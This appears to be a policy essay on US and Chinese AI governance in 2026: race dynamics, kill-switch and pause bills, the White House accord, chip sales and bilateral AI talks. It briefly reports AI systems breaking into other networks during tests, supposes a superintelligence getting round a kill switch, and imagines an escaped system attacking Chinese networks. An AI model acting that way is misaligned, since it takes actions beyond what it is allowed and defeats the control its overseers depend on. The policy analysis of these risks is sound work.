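Pressure to slow AI development grew in the summer of 2026, after AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' networks during tests. In July members of the House of Representatives proposed a law requiring an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing the development of advanced AI. Both bills address the risk of losing control of AI more directly than anything the government has adopted. If Rendall and colleagues are right that a superintelligence could get round a kill switch, requiring one would offer less protection than a ban.

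On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a stag hunt, a pause requires trust, which such tools could help supply.

The argument intensified in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th, warning that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). Competitors rarely ask for the same restriction, though a company gives up little by supporting a common rule until the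 rule exists.

Trump's answer, in the words of a New York Times headline of 14 September, was that "a smart president is all that's needed" to rein in AI. He denied that a law was needed, though he didn't quite deny that AI might need reining in. Rendall and colleagues record that he also declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would keep its lead over China.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors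 by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord is the administration's measure most likely to have been motivated in part by fear of losing control. It came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. But the timing is the only real evidence, and politicians often sign voluntary agreements to avoid stricter laws. The accord's value will depend on what the standards require auditors to test. To check for loss of control, they would have to test whether a company can detect and stop a disobedient system, not just review cybersecurity and paperwork. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

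Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait is the part that deals with an intelligence explosion, because it would put a gap between one generation of AI and the next. It would also reduce the American lead over China, which American experts think may be six months or less. If progress stopped completely during each wait, one wait would use up roughly a third to a half of a six-month lead, and two or three would use up all of it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since companies could do other work in the meantime and China would have less to copy while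 they waited. Even so, a law that applied only to American companies could be hard to keep after the first few waits unless China adopted something similar.

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep smaller competitors out. The suspicion is fair, because large developers can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than new ones can, and a bill that Anthropic had privately circulated in Congress was milder than Amodei's public proposals. Under that bill the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). But a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. The dispute ought to be decided by how likely AI is to escape control, and whether the plan favors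 big companies has no bearing on that.

### Selling chips to the rival

Some American conduct doesn't look like a race, because in the theory of races a leader that fears losing doesn't sell its rival the equipment to catch up. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 was far more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously designed to comply with export limits, although Trump didn't extend the permission to the company's newest models.

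Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. This argument makes sense if winning means having the largest AI ecosystem, as it does in the Action Plan, but much less sense if the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. The sales are therefore some evidence that the White House doesn't hold the belief that makes a race to superintelligence seem necessary, or at least doesn't act on it consistently.

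People are also getting around the controls that remain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026).

The campaign against Anthropic is just as hard to reconcile with a determined race. A government that believed its survival depended on finishing first would be unlikely to blacklist one of the country's best AI developers over two contract conditions. The Decoder reports that researchers at Georgetown University think that the United States still leads China in computing power and military experience, but that slow procurement and conflicts with AI companies are weakening its position.

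In February 2026, the American delegation to an AI summit in India argued for rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three months later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The administration seems more willing to bargain with China directly than to accept rules from an international body.

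## What China has done

American officials and companies often justify developing AI quickly by saying that China won't slow down. Chinese companies do build advanced AI, and some say they want to build superintelligence. For this to be a race, China would also have to be speeding up because it fears that the United States will finish first, and giving up some safety to do so. As of December 2026, there is little public evidence of this, though an American government could not safely ignore it.

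### Evidence for a race

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, has made the clearest statement of intent to develop superintelligence. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was now a certainty, but only a starting point toward the final goal of superintelligence. He described a process close to an intelligence explosion, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and eventually improves itself until it surpasses them.

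Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said the company would invest more. The original commitment was about $18 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2025. Wu was also promoting a product, since Alibaba rents out computing power and benefits if customers believe they will soon need much more of it.

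Senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was more optimistic. He thought that once someone has shown a technical path works, Chinese teams can catch up quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars.

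Yao was describing a strategy of following closely. This puts nearly as much pressure on an American government as a race would, because in either case an intelligence service could truthfully report that China was six months behind. But if the leader slowed down, a follower that depends on the leader's discoveries would also slow down, at least for a while, whereas a rival determined to finish first would use the opportunity to overtake.

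*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, makes the strongest case that the Chinese state itself wants AGI. It argues that Beijing sees no conflict between pursuing AGI and using ordinary AI, because each helps the other. Its evidence includes an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 and the "AI+" plan that China's cabinet issued that August, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It also describes a "new national system" in which state bodies, leading laboratories and companies work together.

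The plan's numerical targets are weaker evidence than they seem, because China could meet them without building anything close to superintelligence. Under the targets, new AI devices and software agents would reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

By mid-2026 DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model had surprised Washington, was partly state-owned and had no conventional business model, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Its value rested on its reputation as a national champion and the expectation of state support. It was also adding images and other kinds of data to its models because it considered this necessary for AGI. The Chinese state therefore has a stake in at least one company that is pursuing AGI, though this doesn't show that Beijing bought the stake for that reason.

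China may also be trying a different route. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a trial of "embodied" AI, in which software agents learn by interacting with their surroundings, and plans to extend it across the country. Another CSET report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, calls general AI a key strategic goal of research in both China and the United States. If the Wuhan approach worked, Americans who watched only chips and chatbots could miss it. However, exploring an alternative does not show that China is in a hurry.

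Military purchases are weaker evidence about superintelligence. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, for uses such as autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance and predicting when equipment will need repair. That was about a tenth of what Alibaba later promised to invest each year. The data are old and leave out secret contracts, but they show that the military was buying AI for narrow tasks.

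### Evidence against one

The best-known sceptic is Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while American companies pursue superintelligence. He writes in The Wire China that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which use the idea of a Chinese AGI to justify it. Elsewhere, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

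*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of his co-authors, traces how the story spread. Technology companies repeated it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups that had inside knowledge and stood to gain from a competitive policy exaggerated a foreign threat.

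This explains why Americans might believe, on poor evidence, that China is racing to develop superintelligence, but people with a motive to make a claim can still be right. Judging the claim requires separate evidence about China.

ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, from April 2025, presents the evidence as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. They disagree about whether officials are committed to AGI, whether the top laboratories think it feasible and near, whether investors are funding it, and whether DeepSeek's success changed anything. The Believer points out that China's leaders have backed AI for at least a decade and set up large state funds for it. DeepSeek's success also brought new investment promises and high-level meetings.

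The Skeptic has the stronger case about what the government had done by then. Xi Jinping sometimes invoked the national effort that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite, but he had not ordered a similar effort for AGI. The excitement about DeepSeek led mostly to applications, as companies added its models to products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

Little of the later evidence overturns this. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, is puzzled that Beijing seems not to care about a race to AGI, even though it agrees with Washington on what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An American visitor to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World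 AI Conference* (2026), reported seeing humanoid robots and booths selling the parts that move their fingers.

The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, so an official document that seems to promise AGI may be promising something much more ordinary. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* notes that Chinese academics and executives often mean different things by the term, and that a company may have no agreed internal definition. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that it is "all about bubbles". Some of the mentions of AGI in Chinese sources are advertising, and a count of mentions would include them.

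Chinese buyers have also been slow to order the advanced chips that the United States will now sell them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. A country that thought superintelligence was two years away would probably buy every chip it could get, while one that expects a contest lasting decades might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a rival later. But Bessent has an interest in making the sales look harmless, and the smuggling of Nvidia chips suggests that some Chinese buyers are less patient.

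None of this makes Chinese AI safe. A company can release a dangerous model because it is careless or wants customers, even if it isn't racing to build superintelligence. But that is a different problem for the US government, because developing AI faster in the United States would not make a Chinese company more careful.

### What if the race is secret, or starts tomorrow?

People who believe China is racing to develop superintelligence can reply that it would do so in secret. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, so a government's public priorities are weak evidence of what it is doing. Geopolitechs acknowledges that a lack of clear information leads outsiders to wonder whether China is hiding something like a Manhattan Project.

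China could have a secret project, but it would have to be very different from its visible AI work. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country yet shows the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek plans to keep publishing its models, which would be odd if it were central to a secret project. Such a project would also need large numbers of advanced chips, and China has too few. It would need leading researchers too, and someone would probably notice if they disappeared from public life. But a government could take over part of a commercial data centre without satellites detecting the change.

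The more serious worry is that China's policy could change quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue five months later. DeepSeek went from a little-known company to a partly state-owned champion in about a year and a half. If Xi came to believe that superintelligence would decide the contest with the United States, he could direct state funds, chips and companies towards it much faster than an American president could persuade Congress to act.

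China's ability to respond quickly is a good reason to keep watching it and to protect American models from theft, but a poor reason to race now, because China could also react quickly to an American race. The evidence suggests that Beijing has not yet decided whether to race, so American behaviour may still influence its decision.

### What Chinese leaders say about losing control

Xi has spoken about control more directly than Trump has. Opening the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, he called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he repeated the message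 to Trump in Washington in September. He repeated it again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

Chinese officials had already described the danger in more detail. In September 2024 a national standards committee on cybersecurity published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which listed the risk that AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Few official documents anywhere have stated this risk so directly. The PLA Daily article discussed earlier shows that the subject can be discussed in the armed forces too.

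In Chinese policy, however, "control" can mean more than safety. "Secure and controllable" technology has long also meant technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off and whose output the Communist Party can supervise. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control is harder to read that way, but he made it in a speech that also promoted open-source AI and criticised countries for "overstretching" national security. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, present the criticism as a complaint about American limits on sharing technology. A country that is behind could gain from global rules that slow the leader and spread the leader's technology, regardless of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

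Xi's announcements in Shanghai do not show that fear of losing control of AI has led China to give anything up. He named no rule that would make a company stop developing AI. The most concrete result was a new World AI Cooperation Organization. China also offered 5,000 training places for developing countries, application centres and a weather-warning system. These measures may be useful, but they spread AI rather than restrain it.

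China's domestic rules go further than American ones in some ways. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have been subject to binding rules, but these mainly cover content and data. The 2024 framework is non-binding guidance. A change to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The same article also commits it to supporting research on algorithms and building more computing power. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", SpaceDaily reported. Judging by its laws, China's government wants both development and security and has not yet had to choose between them.

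### What the two governments have agreed

The two countries have held official talks on the risks of AI since May 2024, when their diplomats met in Geneva. The table shows the main steps.

| Date and place | What they agreed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing beyond exchanging views | That officials met |
| November 2024, Lima | People, not AI, control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' statements, but not their command systems |
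| May 2026, Beijing | To start a new dialogue on AI | That officials met later |
| September 2026, Washington | To talk again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents | Whether the channel opens and anyone uses it |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | A person takes part in any major military operation, by the American account | Very little |

Biden and Xi's nuclear statement in Lima was the first time the two countries had set a shared limit on military AI. Neither can inspect the other's launch systems to check compliance. But inspection matters less here than it would for a pause on superintelligence, because each country has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. This self-deterrence means a government would want to keep the promise even if it thought its rival was breaking it. Giving up superintelligence could be a far greater sacrifice, and a government that suspected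 its rival of cheating would be much more tempted to cheat too.

Trump and Xi mainly discussed trade when they met in South Korea in October 2025. They returned to AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University credits that meeting with helping to frame the subject more pragmatically. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the new channels as promising but uncertain. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

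Later that month Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements. Their wording is almost identical, but the American version calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese version calls it AI. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the two governments give different accounts of what to call the technology, outsiders should be cautious about either side's account of a private promise.

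If an AI system escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick explanation through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But on 12 November officials were still developing the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A government would also have to be willing to use it. A rival can learn something about how far a project has got from an accident report, and in Ding's model, that can be enough to keep a laboratory silent.

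The governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models. This could do more to prevent loss of control than the channel, since better tests might reveal a dangerous system before anyone releases it. The governments have not yet said publicly whether they will share the most important tests, such as those for deception.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed military AI. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nobody has defined "major" or "involved", so a commander who approves a hundred targets a minute on a machine's advice could count as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not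 affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China and the United States could keep every promise they have made so far and still race to superintelligence, because none of the promises limits how capable a system either may build. The promises are valuable because they establish a habit of talking and provide a few shared phrases that later negotiators could make more exact. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

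### How a mistaken belief could come true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread. This could happen without anyone behaving foolishly.

In the RAND game with a shared danger of 3, the United States does better to hold back only if it is at least about 53% sure that China will. Suppose it starts out 70% sure, then sees China build a huge data centre. It would expect to see this 90% of the time if China were racing, and 60% of the time if China only wanted to spread AI through its economy. The United States should now be about 61% sure that China is holding back. A second data centre lowers this to about 51%, so the United States accelerates. China, which was not racing, now does better to accelerate too, and the American analysts who predicted a Chinese race appear to have been right.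 Each country ends up with a payoff of 3 when it could have had 6.

If exaggerated warnings had lowered the starting figure to 60%, a single data centre would have been enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore matters even to readers who think he underrates China's ambitions. The numbers are invented, but the imaginary missile gap led to a real Soviet build-up in much the same way.

Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. They could view an American offer to slow down with the same suspicion.

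Acting on the belief also removes evidence that could correct it. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. There may have been good security reasons for both decisions. But American researchers who no longer meet their Chinese counterparts know less about their work, so the US government has less information and has to rely more on its fears.

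Rendall and colleagues would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety and sharing methods for keeping AI under control. They cite a precedent from the Cold War arms race, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because a Soviet missile launched without Moscow's permission would have been as deadly as an authorised one. A reliable method for controlling AI would be worth sharing for the same reason, whether or not China is racing, provided it didn't also make Chinese systems much more capable.
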